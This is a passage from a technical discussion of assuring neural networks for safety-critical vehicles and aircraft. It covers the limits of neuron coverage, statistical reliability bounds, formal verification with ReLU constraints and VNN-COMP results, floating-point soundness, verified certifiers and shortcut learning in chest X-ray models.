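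Coverage is a good measure of a test suite only if suites with higher coverage generally find more faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) gives an early reason to doubt that they do. Many studies had counted adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a network, as faults. In the paper's preliminary experiments, these examples appeared throughout the finely divided space that the coverage measures define, while natural inputs were very sparse there. The paper attributes the faults reported in earlier studies mainly to the search for adversarial examples rather than to high coverage.

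Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link on a larger scale. They added a term to two standard methods of generating adversarial examples that rewards more even activity across neurons, which raises neuron coverage. By varying the strength of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. They then calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network for each combination of eight networks, two attack methods and four thresholds, which gave 64 results.

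Only two of the 64 correlations were strongly positive, at 0.75 and 0.76, and both came from the same small network for recognising digits. Thirty-three were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. In one experiment with handwritten digits, the researchers raised coverage by about 40 per cent, and the network then classified 45 per cent of the images as 8. Images of an 8 already activated more neurons than images of most other digits, so making other digits look like an 8 was an easy way to raise coverage.

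The negative correlations need cautious interpretation because the added term competes with the attack for control of the same image, so a stronger term could weaken the attack even if coverage itself did no harm. The attacks' average success rate fell from 65 per cent without the term to 35 per cent at its greatest strength. But if coverage were a reliable sign of a good test suite, strong positive correlations should have been common. Harel-Canada and colleagues also found no strong positive correlation between coverage and fault detection in suites generated by DeepXplore. Some of the driving images from DeepXplore and a similar program were completely white but kept their original steering labels.

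Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, asked whether coverage helps developers improve a network. They generated tests with a coverage-guided program and retrained networks on them. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), coverage rose but the networks' quality did not rise with it, and the coverage-guided program was less effective than an ordinary adversarial attack.

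Research on new coverage measures has continued, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys the field. One of the most prominent measures is Neural Coverage, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023. It avoids thresholds by measuring how widely the outputs of each layer's neurons vary, separately and together. In *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (2026), Kim, Humbatova and colleagues object that it lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. For example, if two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger suite includes all the original tests.

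Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, which makes the score depend on the order of the tests. It is 62.5 if 5 and −5 come first, because all four tests then count, but it stays at 100 if 10 and −10 come first. Reordering the tests lowered coverage by up to 10.42 per cent in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The measure also has no maximum, so a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues dispute the evidence that Neural Coverage beats earlier measures, because its designers assumed that a more diverse test suite must have higher coverage.

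Critics hold neuron coverage to a standard that ordinary code coverage may not meet. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite research that found little correlation between code coverage and fault detection in conventional software. In certification, though, coverage is mainly used to find code that the tests missed, and a reviewer who sees an untested line such as `Warn := False` knows what to ask. If neuron 137 stays inactive in every test, the developers don't know whether they need pictures of wheelchairs or of frost, or whether the neuron has any use at all.

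High coverage can also be misleading. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that it may only mean the test set shares the training set's biases. If no wheelchair user appears in the training data, the network may have no neuron that responds to wheelchairs, and full coverage would not reveal the omission. Cofer likewise lists missing requirements and insufficient data among the problems structural coverage cannot detect.

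### Testing every input of a small network

Developers of small networks can sometimes measure coverage of the inputs instead. Cofer suggests this for low-complexity systems, where developers can test the operating conditions at high resolution. For example, a collision-avoidance network like those for ACAS Xu has five inputs. Testing 100 values of each gives 10¹⁰ combinations, and a computer running a million tests per second could check the network's outputs against the original tables in under three hours.

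This leaves the gaps between the tested values untested, and function B had its fault in such a gap. Cofer also proposes quantising the inputs, which means rounding them to values from a fixed set. If the system first rounds every measurement to the nearest tested value, the network never receives an untested input in flight. Developers would still have to show that the rounding does not make the advice worse.

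The method is infeasible for the lane-change network, because testing every combination of even two values for each of its 84 inputs would take the same computer about 600 billion years. Developers of such a network can test only a sample of inputs, so they need a way to infer from the sample how the network behaves on the rest.

### What a run of successful tests shows

Suppose a network passes n independent tests without a failure, and each test has the same unknown probability p of failing. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit with 95 per cent confidence, engineers look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

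(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 successful tests, the failure probability is below about 1 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. The same calculation works for hours of operation if failures occur at a constant rate.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 units running |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 3 × 10⁵ | About 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 3 × 10⁷ | About 34 years |
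| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 × 10⁹ | About 3,400 years |

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems. The table also gives 3 × 10⁹ hours for the standard's most demanding level, rising to 4.6 × 10⁹ hours for 99 per cent confidence.

Butler and Finelli reached the same practical conclusion by calculating how long it would take for a first failure to appear. Littlewood and Strigini also concluded in 1993 that nobody can confirm such extreme reliability for software-based systems. In a Bayesian calculation, if an engineer starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is only one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore give only an even chance of surviving the next thousand, and little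 evidence about the next million.

A single failure only raises the upper limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. But if the developers fix the fault, they have new software and normally have to start counting again. Daniels and Tudor allow an exception where developers can justify keeping the earlier data. A programmer who has changed one line may be able to argue that the rest of the program behaves as before. Retraining a network can change nearly all its weights, which would make that argument much harder.

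### Whether the tests are independent and representative

The rule of 3/n assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as the inputs in service. Both assumptions are easy to break with images.

Consecutive frames of a video are far from independent. A pedestrian detector might process ten images a second and make no mistakes in three million images, or about 83 hours of driving. If the images were independent, the rule of three would put the error rate below 1 in a million. But if each pedestrian stays in view for 100 images and the detector gets either all of those images right or all of them wrong, the developers have tested it on only 30,000 pedestrians, and the limit rises to 1 in 10,000.

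An unrepresentative sample can be even more misleading. Suppose a detector passes 300,000 independent tests, of which only 30 are in snow. Its overall error rate appears to be below about 1 in 100,000, but the 30 snow tests only show that its error rate in snow is below about 10 per cent. If 5 per cent of driving takes place in snow, the overall error rate could be as high as 1 in 200, even if the detector is perfect in other weather. Developers can only correct for conditions they have thought to record, such as snow.

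Surrogate networks are easier to test, since engineers can generate inputs with a simulator and already have the right answers. At a million tests per second, three billion tests take 50 minutes, and passing all of them would put the error rate per input below 10⁻⁹. This result applies only to the mix of situations that the simulator generates, so engineers still have to justify that mix. Fast testing is less useful for camera images because people have to collect the images and label them correctly.

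### Why ordinary software has no failure rate

Hardware engineers routinely assign failure rates to components, and safety assessors combine them to estimate a whole system's risk. Software certified under DO-178C does not normally have a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor quote the standard's warning that a design assurance level does not imply a failure rate and that assessors cannot use it as if it did. DO-178C also gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because its writers lacked confidence in the results. IEC 61508, by contrast, accepts statistical arguments.

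Daniels and Tudor side with DO-178C. They object that the probability of failure is not the same on every run. For example, a program with a 16-bit counter may work 65,535 times and then fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a fault, and fail the next day. After those hours, the 3/n rule would have put its failure rate below about 1 in 12,000 hours.

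Ladkin and Littlewood, whose work is disputed, agree that software always fails in the same way in exactly the same circumstances. But nobody knows when those circumstances will occur, so failures in service still form a random process. Butler and Finelli model software in the same way. On this view, a failure rate belongs to a program in a particular environment, and the leap-year test gave the wrong answer because its sample of dates was unrepresentative.

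The example of the counter does not apply to a network with fixed weights and no memory between inputs, since its output for an image does not depend on how many images came before. The software around it may still have counters. The leap-year example applies fully, because tests can miss a new kind of vehicle or an unusual type of snow just as they can miss 29 February.

Engineers normally fix the faults they find in ordinary software, and the failure rate due to the faults they have not found is usually too low to measure. A vision network, by contrast, may miss 1 per cent of pedestrians in its test images, and its developers may have no way to remove the errors one by one. Its error rate is high enough to measure, so safety assessors could include it in their calculations, as they do with hardware failure rates.

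### From image errors to system failures

An error rate of 1 per cent looks hopeless beside the targets for critical systems. Butler and Finelli show how to convert one into the other. If a system receives K inputs per hour for t hours and each has a probability p of causing a failure, then

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ Ktp

At ten inputs per second, a network processes 360,000 inputs during a ten-hour flight. To keep the probability P of a failure during the flight at 10⁻⁹, the probability p of a failure on each input has to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is too low for any image set to demonstrate.

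An error on one image need not cause a system failure. A car that processes ten images of a pedestrian every second can tolerate an error on one of them, and radar may detect a person the camera misses. Engineers could then measure the error rate per image and use it to calculate the system's much lower failure rate.

This is sound if they also know how often the errors happen together. In a hypothetical example, a car fails to brake only if its detector misses a pedestrian in five consecutive images. Detector X misses each pedestrian in a random 1 per cent of images. Detector Y has a slightly lower error rate for most pedestrians but fails to detect 1 in 1,000 in any image, perhaps because that person uses a wheelchair.

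| | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians it never sees | None | 1 in 1,000 |
| Miss rate per image for everyone else | 1% | 0.9% |
| Average miss rate per image | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of five misses in a row | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

Counting the images a network gets wrong cannot distinguish X from Y, although Y is ten million times as likely to cause a failure to brake. Developers should therefore test whole encounters with pedestrians. About 3,000 independent encounters without a failure would put an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate per encounter, but a limit of 1 in 10 billion would require about 30 billion.

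Adding a second sensor or network raises the same problem. Butler and Finelli argue that when the target is extreme reliability, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently, because measuring how often they fail together takes as much testing as measuring the reliability of the whole system. Daniels and Tudor describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs were individually very reliable but failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two networks trained on the same pictures have an obvious reason to fail together, because the same examples are missing from their training data.

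Even a modest shared weakness makes two sensors fail together much more often. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. Now suppose all the misses happen in heavy rain, which makes up 1 per cent of driving. Each sensor then misses 10 per cent of pedestrians in the rain, and even if their failures there are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters overall.

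Redundancy is still worth having. Using Knight and Leveson's data, Hatton calculated that three programs with a majority vote were on average 5 to 9 times as reliable as one. An improvement of that size is also small enough to check by testing. If a developer claims that a second sensor reduces failures from 1 in 1,000 encounters to 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 independent encounters without a failure to support the claim. A claim of 1 in a million would require about three million.

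## Implementation correctness by mathematical proof

Function B, the braking network that ignores an obstacle 25 metres away, can pass tests at five other distances because its fault lies between them. A mathematical proof leaves no such gaps because it covers every distance in a range. Neural networks suit this kind of analysis in one respect. A layered ReLU network with fixed weights consists only of sums, multiplications and on-off switches, so engineers can write all of it as a set of constraints.

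### Turning a network into constraints

Engineers first write the property as a range of inputs and a condition on the output. For the braking network, the property might be that the brake command is at least 0.2 at every distance from 0 to 30 metres. A program called a verifier then looks for a violation, which in this example is a distance in that range where the command is below 0.2. If the verifier finds one, engineers can run the network on that input and see the fault. If the verifier proves that no violation exists, the property holds for every input in the range.

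The weighted sums in a network are already linear equations, which standard solvers handle well. ReLU is not linear, but engineers can describe it with linear constraints and one extra variable s, which must be either 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron computes y = ReLU(z), and z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Four inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u × s
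- y ≤ z − l × (1 − s)

If s = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y to equal z. If s = 0, the first and third force y to be 0.

For the neuron ReLU(d − 20) in function B, z = d − 20 runs from −20 to 10 over distances from 0 to 30 metres, so the last two inequalities become y ≤ 10s and y ≤ d − 20 + 20(1 − s). At 25 metres, the second inequality requires y to be at least 5. With s = 1, the fourth limits y to at most 5, so y is 5, which is correct. With s = 0, the third limits y to at most 0, which contradicts the second, so the solver cannot treat the neuron as off.

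Two of B's four neurons need no such variable in this range, because ReLU(40 − d) is always on and ReLU(d − 30) always outputs 0. The other two give four cases:

| ReLU(d − 20) | ReLU(d − 25) | Distances | Brake command | Lowest command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 to 20 m | 1 − 0.025d | 0.5 |
| on | off | 20 to 25 m | 2.5 − 0.1d | 0 |
| on | on | 25 to 30 m | 0.05d − 1.25 | 0 |
| off | on | none | | |

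The solver finds the violation at 25 metres without being given that distance to check. Function A has a single neuron, which is always on in this range, so its command is 1 − 0.025d and never falls below 0.25. This calculation proves the property for every distance in the range.

### Bounds and the cost of splitting

A network with n undecided neurons can have up to 2ⁿ cases, so verifiers try to avoid checking each one. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes the usual method, bound propagation, which calculates bounds for each layer from those of the layer before.

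Network P, which outputs the higher of two temperature readings a and b, shows how it works:

P(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b)

Suppose both readings lie between 0 and 100, and the property to prove is that the output never exceeds 100. The last two terms then simplify to b. The first term and b are each at most 100, so adding their limits gives an upper limit of 200 for the output. This limit is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the first term can reach 100 only when b is 0.

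A tighter method tracks how the terms depend on the inputs. It bounds each undecided ReLU above by the line y = u(z − l)/(u − l) and below by the line y = αz, for any α from 0 to 1. For ReLU(a − b), the upper line is (a − b + 100)/2. Adding b gives (a + b + 100)/2, which is at most 150. To get the exact answer, the verifier has to split the neuron into its two cases. The output is a if a is at least b, and b otherwise, so it is at most 100 in both cases.

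Many modern verifiers combine these steps. They calculate bounds, split a neuron or an input range only where the bounds are inconclusive, and recalculate. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proven is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. A verifier that calculates bounds without splitting is sound but incomplete, so it may return "unknown". Kwiatkowska and Zhang note that incomplete methods scale better to large networks.

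No known method avoids exponential time in every case, because the general problem is NP-complete. One of the test problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) shows why by translating 3-SAT, a classic logic puzzle, into ReLU networks. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 if that clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more neurons per variable can rule out inputs between 0 and 1, since over that range ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 only at 0 and 1.

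A verifier that could always decide quickly whether all these outputs can be 0 together could also solve 3-SAT quickly, which nobody knows how to do. The problem is also no harder than 3-SAT, because given the right on-off pattern, one linear calculation can confirm a violation.

Verification researchers reply that typical cases are easier than the worst case. Bounds often show that a neuron is always on or always off, so the verifier does not need to split it. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, and the competition includes some of these networks.

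### The highway case study

Cheng and colleagues applied the constraint method to their lane-change network. Its 84 inputs describe the car's own speed profile, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the condition of the road. Its output is a probability distribution over actions, each consisting of a sideways speed and a forward acceleration. The rule was that the network must never suggest a high speed to the left when there is a vehicle on the left. They expressed this as a limit on the mean of the distribution.

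The networks they trained on the same checked data each had four layers, with 10 to 60 neurons per layer. They then used a solver, running on 12 processor cores, to search for the highest leftward speed that each network could output when a vehicle was on the left.

| Neurons | Highest leftward speed (m/s) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.688 | 5.4 |
| 4 × 20 | 0.467 | 549.1 |
| 4 × 25 | 2.109 | 28.2 |
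| 4 × 40 | 1.959 | 645.9 |
| 4 × 50 | 1.728 | 13,351.2 |
| 4 × 60 | No maximum found | Time-out |
| 4 × 60 | Proved never above 3 | 11,059.8 |

The main result, shown in the middle column, is that the worst suggestion of one network was 4.5 times as fast as that of another, although all the networks learned from the same checked data. Cheng and colleagues report that not all the networks satisfied the rule, but they don't give the limit as a number. With a limit of 1 m/s, for example, the two smallest networks would pass and the next three would fail. Inspecting the data again could not have revealed this difference. A developer could use these results to choose the 4 × 20 network and discard the others, which neither data validation nor a modest set of tests would make possible.

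The solving times are less encouraging. The solver took 3.7 hours on the 4 × 50 network and never found the maximum for the 4 × 60 network, though it could still prove a limit of 3 m/s for the latter in about three hours. Proving a limit is easier because the solver can discard a group of cases as soon as their upper bound falls below 3 m/s, whereas finding the maximum requires narrowing the bounds until they meet.

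However, 3 m/s is a weak limit. A car moving sideways at that speed crosses a 3.5-metre lane in less than 1.2 seconds, and every other network in the table also stays below it, including any that broke the rule. The choice of the mean also matters, because a network that gives equal weight to moving left and right at 2 m/s has a mean of 0, but a car that picked either direction would swerve. The proof would be correct in both cases, but people would still have to judge whether the property was the right one.

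### From Reluplex to the current competition

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system whose networks copy existing tables, provided the oldest benchmark in the field. Katz and colleagues used it in 2017 to test an algorithm called Reluplex. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues explain the approach in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. To look for a violation of a property, the solver treats each neuron's weighted sum and its output as separate variables and at first ignores the ReLU that connects them. If this easier problem has no solution, the property holds. If a solution obeys every ReLU, it is a real violation. Otherwise, the solver can split a neuron into its on and off cases and try again, though Reluplex postpones this for as long as possible.

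The ACAS Xu benchmark consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Four of its ten properties apply to every network and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem.

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Its organisers scheduled the seventh round for July 2026 in Lisbon. Seven tools completed the 2025 round, which had 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. A tool earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. The table shows the results for the regular benchmarks. The last two columns count answers that the organisers judged wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample, first under a strict rule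 and then under one that tolerated tiny numerical differences.

| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Violations found | Wrong (strict) | Wrong (tolerant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 0 | 0 |
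| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 437 |

Scores are relative to the best tool on each benchmark, which gets 100 points, so α,β-CROWN's score means that it was nearly always the best, not that it solved 98 per cent of the problems. SobolBox samples inputs instead of constructing proofs, so the results in its "proved" column are high-confidence guesses.

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. This is a large advance on 240 neurons, although the number of parameters is a poor guide to what verifiers can do. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems let only a single pixel change. The benchmark's proposers also simplified the more modern designs, producing networks that nobody would use in a car. They cut the vision transformers to two or three layers, which classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test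 images correctly. For the object detector, they replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one.

### Properties of images

The highway rule refers to named inputs, but nobody can write "there is a pedestrian in the picture" as a range of pixel values. Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness. They take one image x with a known label and prove that the network gives that label to every image in which no pixel differs from x by more than a small amount ε.

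Local robustness is worth having. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph in which changing one pixel to green made a network classify a red traffic light as green. But local robustness covers only images almost identical to one that somebody has already labelled.

Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured how much this leaves out. They used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The largest ε in the 2021 competition was 0.05, and no two images of the same digit were that close. In one example, the nearest training image to a test image of a 1 differed from it by 0.53 in at least one pixel. The network misclassified another image, 0.2 away from the same training image, as an 8. Any provable region around the training image must therefore stop short of 0.2 and cannot reach the test image. Geng and colleagues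 conclude that proofs around every training image would cover none of the test images.

The measure of distance explains part of this result. If someone writes the same digit one pixel further to the left, some pixels change from black to white, which is the largest possible difference. A small ε therefore excludes changes that people would hardly notice. Another competition benchmark, MetaRoom, covers camera movements instead, but these are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

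Verification researchers have several replies. One is to concentrate on networks with meaningful inputs. Collins Aerospace contributed a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings over time. Its required properties include monotonicity (the estimate must move in the expected direction when certain readings change) and "if-then" rules that give an expected range of life for given ranges of readings. An engineer can judge such rules without looking at the network.

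When a network takes camera images as input, researchers can put a second network in front of it to generate those images. One benchmark does this with a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. A verifier can then prove properties of the combined network for every position and heading in a range. The proof covers only the generated images, so someone still has to show that these are close enough to what a real camera would record.

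Even a property that engineers can express may be hard to review. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a robustness rule that takes one line of mathematics fills a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the format that most verifiers read. A reviewer could easily miss a wrong sign in such a file, and the verifier would then prove the wrong property. Cordeiro and colleagues also describe two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, that let engineers write the rule compactly and link it to a dataset. In December 2025, VNN-LIB's developers announced version 2.0 of the format on vnn-list, the field's mailing list.

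### Activation patterns as specifications

Geng and colleagues propose describing inputs by what happens inside the network instead of by their pixels. Two images of a 1 may look very different and still switch many of the same neurons on and off. To find the shared pattern, they run all the training images of a digit through the network and keep only the neurons that are in the same state, on or off, for at least 99 per cent of the images. A verifier then has to prove that every possible image with this pattern gets the right label.

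Fixing neurons also makes the proof easier. A neuron that the pattern fixes needs no 0-or-1 variable, so the verifier has fewer cases to check.

For the digit 1, the verifier proved the property for the whole pattern, without any limit on ε. The pattern covered 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84 per cent. With a threshold that admits only neurons that behave the same way for every training image of a 1, the pattern covers 99 per cent of the test images, but it also includes images that the network misclassifies. With the 99 per cent threshold, Geng and colleagues also proved that no image can match the patterns of two different digits.

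Results on harder images were weaker. Geng and colleagues took seven CIFAR-10 images known not to be robust and combined a pattern with a limit on ε. At the largest ε, ten times the earlier bound, the verifier succeeded for three of the seven images, and it checked only whether the network could confuse each label with one specific other label.

An activation pattern has a more basic weakness as a specification, because it comes from the network being verified. Suppose a network has learned to treat wheelchair users as bicycles. Pictures of wheelchair users will then match the bicycle pattern, and the verifier will correctly prove that the network labels everything with that pattern a bicycle. A requirement is useful because people can write it independently of the implementation and find that the two disagree. Activation patterns seem more suitable for monitoring. A system could warn its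 operator when an image matches no proven pattern, since no proof then covers the network's answer. Geng and colleagues themselves suggest using the patterns as certificates for individual predictions.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most proofs about networks assume exact real numbers, while the computer in a car or an aircraft typically uses floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) illustrates the difference with short sums such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, this sum gives 0 because the format has too few digits to store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. The same sum gives 1 in double precision, which keeps more digits.

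The order of the additions also affects the result. In double precision with rounding down, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. Hardware that runs many additions in parallel may change their order from one run to the next, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for a network computed with real numbers but unsound for the same network as deployed. They also built networks that behaved well in theory but badly on particular hardware or software, and every verifier they tested missed the bad behaviour. Because these networks were deliberately built to misbehave, the result does not show that ordinary networks go wrong in this way. Still, a certifier cannot accept a proof about a supplier's network without asking what arithmetic the proof assumed.

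Because of ordinary rounding, some counterexamples in the 2025 competition violated a property on one machine but satisfied it on another. The organisers therefore scored the results twice, the second time accepting counterexamples that fell short of violating a property by up to a millionth. The number of wrong answers rises in the last column of the table because some properties reported as proved now had an accepted counterexample.

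Floating-point errors can also break properties that seem obvious. Mathematically, SoftSign, an alternative to ReLU, never decreases as its input grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that a 32-bit implementation sometimes does. The paper examines general software verifiers, which account for rounding because they analyse the network's code, but scale poorly to large networks.

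One remedy is to prove a slightly stronger property. If engineers can show that rounding changes the brake command by at most 0.001, a proof that the exact command is at least 0.201 guarantees at least 0.2 in practice. They need a reliable error limit for the actual hardware, which is easier to obtain if the order of operations is fixed. Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, as another way to get proofs that hold in deployment. Cheng and colleagues had already suggested quantised networks, which use low-precision numbers, to make verification faster. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the arithmetic problem for a family of robustness checks that can run alongside the network.

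### Errors in the verifiers

Those checks rely on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the gap between two of a network's scores can change as the input changes. Suppose "pedestrian" leads every other label by 3 points, and the constant is 2 points per unit of change in the image. A change of size 1 can then reduce the lead by at most 2 points, so the label stays the same. The check is fast because the program calculates the constants once and reuses them for every image.

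Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three faults in an existing program of this kind. One appeared when they repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which does not change what the network does. The program then calculated constants that were far too small. It certified that 98.42 per cent of 10,000 test images had the right label and would keep it under a fairly large change, but they found changes that fooled the network for 8,682 of the certified images.

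A second fault made the program certify any output in which all the labels had equal scores, although the slightest change could then determine which label scored highest. The third came from floating-point arithmetic, which rounded the constants for networks with very small weights to 0.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, and proved that the code meets its specification. The replacement uses exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers, but they acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain.

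Desmartin and colleagues consider it close to impossible to prove a full-scale verifier correct in this way, because such verifiers are large and complicated. They prefer to have the verifier produce evidence that a much simpler program can check. When a verifier reports a violation, the evidence is the input that causes it, which anyone can check by running the network on that input. Evidence that no violation exists is harder to provide, because it has to account for every case.

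The proof is a tree of cases with a short calculation at the end of each branch. For network P, the claim to refute might be that the output can reach 101 when both readings, a and b, are at most 100. If a is at least b, the output equals a, so a must be both at most 100 and at least 101. Adding these two constraints gives 101 ≤ 100, which is impossible. The other branch gives the same contradiction for b. In larger problems, the checker multiplies each constraint by a number that the verifier supplies before adding them. The Farkas lemma, a theorem of linear algebra, guarantees that suitable numbers exist whenever linear constraints contradict each other. The checker only has to multiply and add, even though the verifier may need a long search to find the numbers.

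Desmartin and colleagues wrote such a checker for Marabou, a widely used verifier, and proved the checker sound. It confirmed all 456 proofs they tried it on, which concerned two networks with 137 and 32 ReLU neurons. Marabou took 5 to 6 seconds per problem on average, and the checker took about 25. An earlier checker without a correctness proof took a few hundredths of a second at most. Kaulen and colleagues name proofs of this kind as a long-term requirement for the competition, but the two networks tested are smaller than those for ACAS Xu.

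A checked proof would let a reviewer rely on a short proof checker instead of the large program that produced the proof. The reviewer would still have to confirm that the constraints describe the network on board and the rule the engineers meant. If someone has entered "vehicle on the right" for a rule about vehicles on the left, the checker will still accept the proof.

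## Unintended behaviour and the links between the three concepts

Software can meet all its requirements and still be dangerous, because it may also do something that isn't in the requirements. Under DO-178C, verification should therefore give confidence that the software has no unintended functions. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, quotes this rule and an official explanation that structural coverage helps developers satisfy it.

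### An extra branch and a misleading cue

The missing tag and the coverage report each gave reviewers a way to find the `Ground_Test` line that silenced the fuel warning. Each check can also reveal such a line when the other fails. The coverage report would still have listed the line if a programmer had given it a false tag, and the missing tag would still have revealed it if a test had happened to execute it.

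Both checks rely on an unwanted function having a specific location. Cofer explains in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* that engineers can link unintended behaviour in conventional software to specific lines of code or parts of a model. In a trained network, unintended behaviour may emerge from the data.

Take an invented pedestrian detector with two inputs. The first, s, is 1 if the picture contains a person-shaped outline, and the second, c, is 1 if it contains a painted crossing. The network computes

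score = ReLU(0.4s + 0.6c)

and reports a pedestrian if the score is above 0.5. In the training pictures, everybody is on a crossing and no crossing is empty.

| Scene | s | c | Score | Pedestrian reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on a crossing | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | Yes (correct) |
| Empty road, no crossing | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | No (correct) |
| Person away from a crossing | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | No (wrong) |
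| Empty crossing | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | Yes (wrong) |

Test pictures from the same collection would show only the first two scenes. Those scenes switch the neuron on and off and produce both answers, so coverage is complete and the detector passes.

Traces don't help either, since both weights would have the tag "detect pedestrians". A reviewer also couldn't call the weight of 0.6 superfluous, because without it the score for a person on a crossing drops to 0.4 and the detector misses them. Engineers could delete the `Ground_Test` line and keep a working fuel warning, but they couldn't remove this detector's unwanted cue without losing correct detections.

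The fault is easy to see here because the inputs have names. In a real detector, the crossing would be a pattern of pixels that affects many neurons at once.

### X-rays that gave away the hospital

In shortcut learning, a network relies on a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented a case in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*. They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on new images from both places and on images from Indiana University's hospitals.

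They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the two places that supplied its training data, but only 0.815 on those from Indiana.

The likely reason is that pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images, at 34.2 per cent against 1.2 per cent at NIH. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have reached 0.861. A network trained to recognise the source of an image was right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

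Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the mix of training images. When both training sources had the same rate of pneumonia, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from those sources. When one source had ten times the rate of the other, the network scored higher on images from those sources but not on images from Indiana.

The X-ray data are worse than the invented pedestrian data in that they favour the shortcut. Knowing the hospital improves predictions on held-out images, so a developer who trained 50 copies and kept the one with the best score would probably be selecting for the shortcut. The pedestrian data permit the shortcut without favouring it, because any two positive weights that add up to 1 fit the pictures perfectly, and training with another random seed might avoid it.

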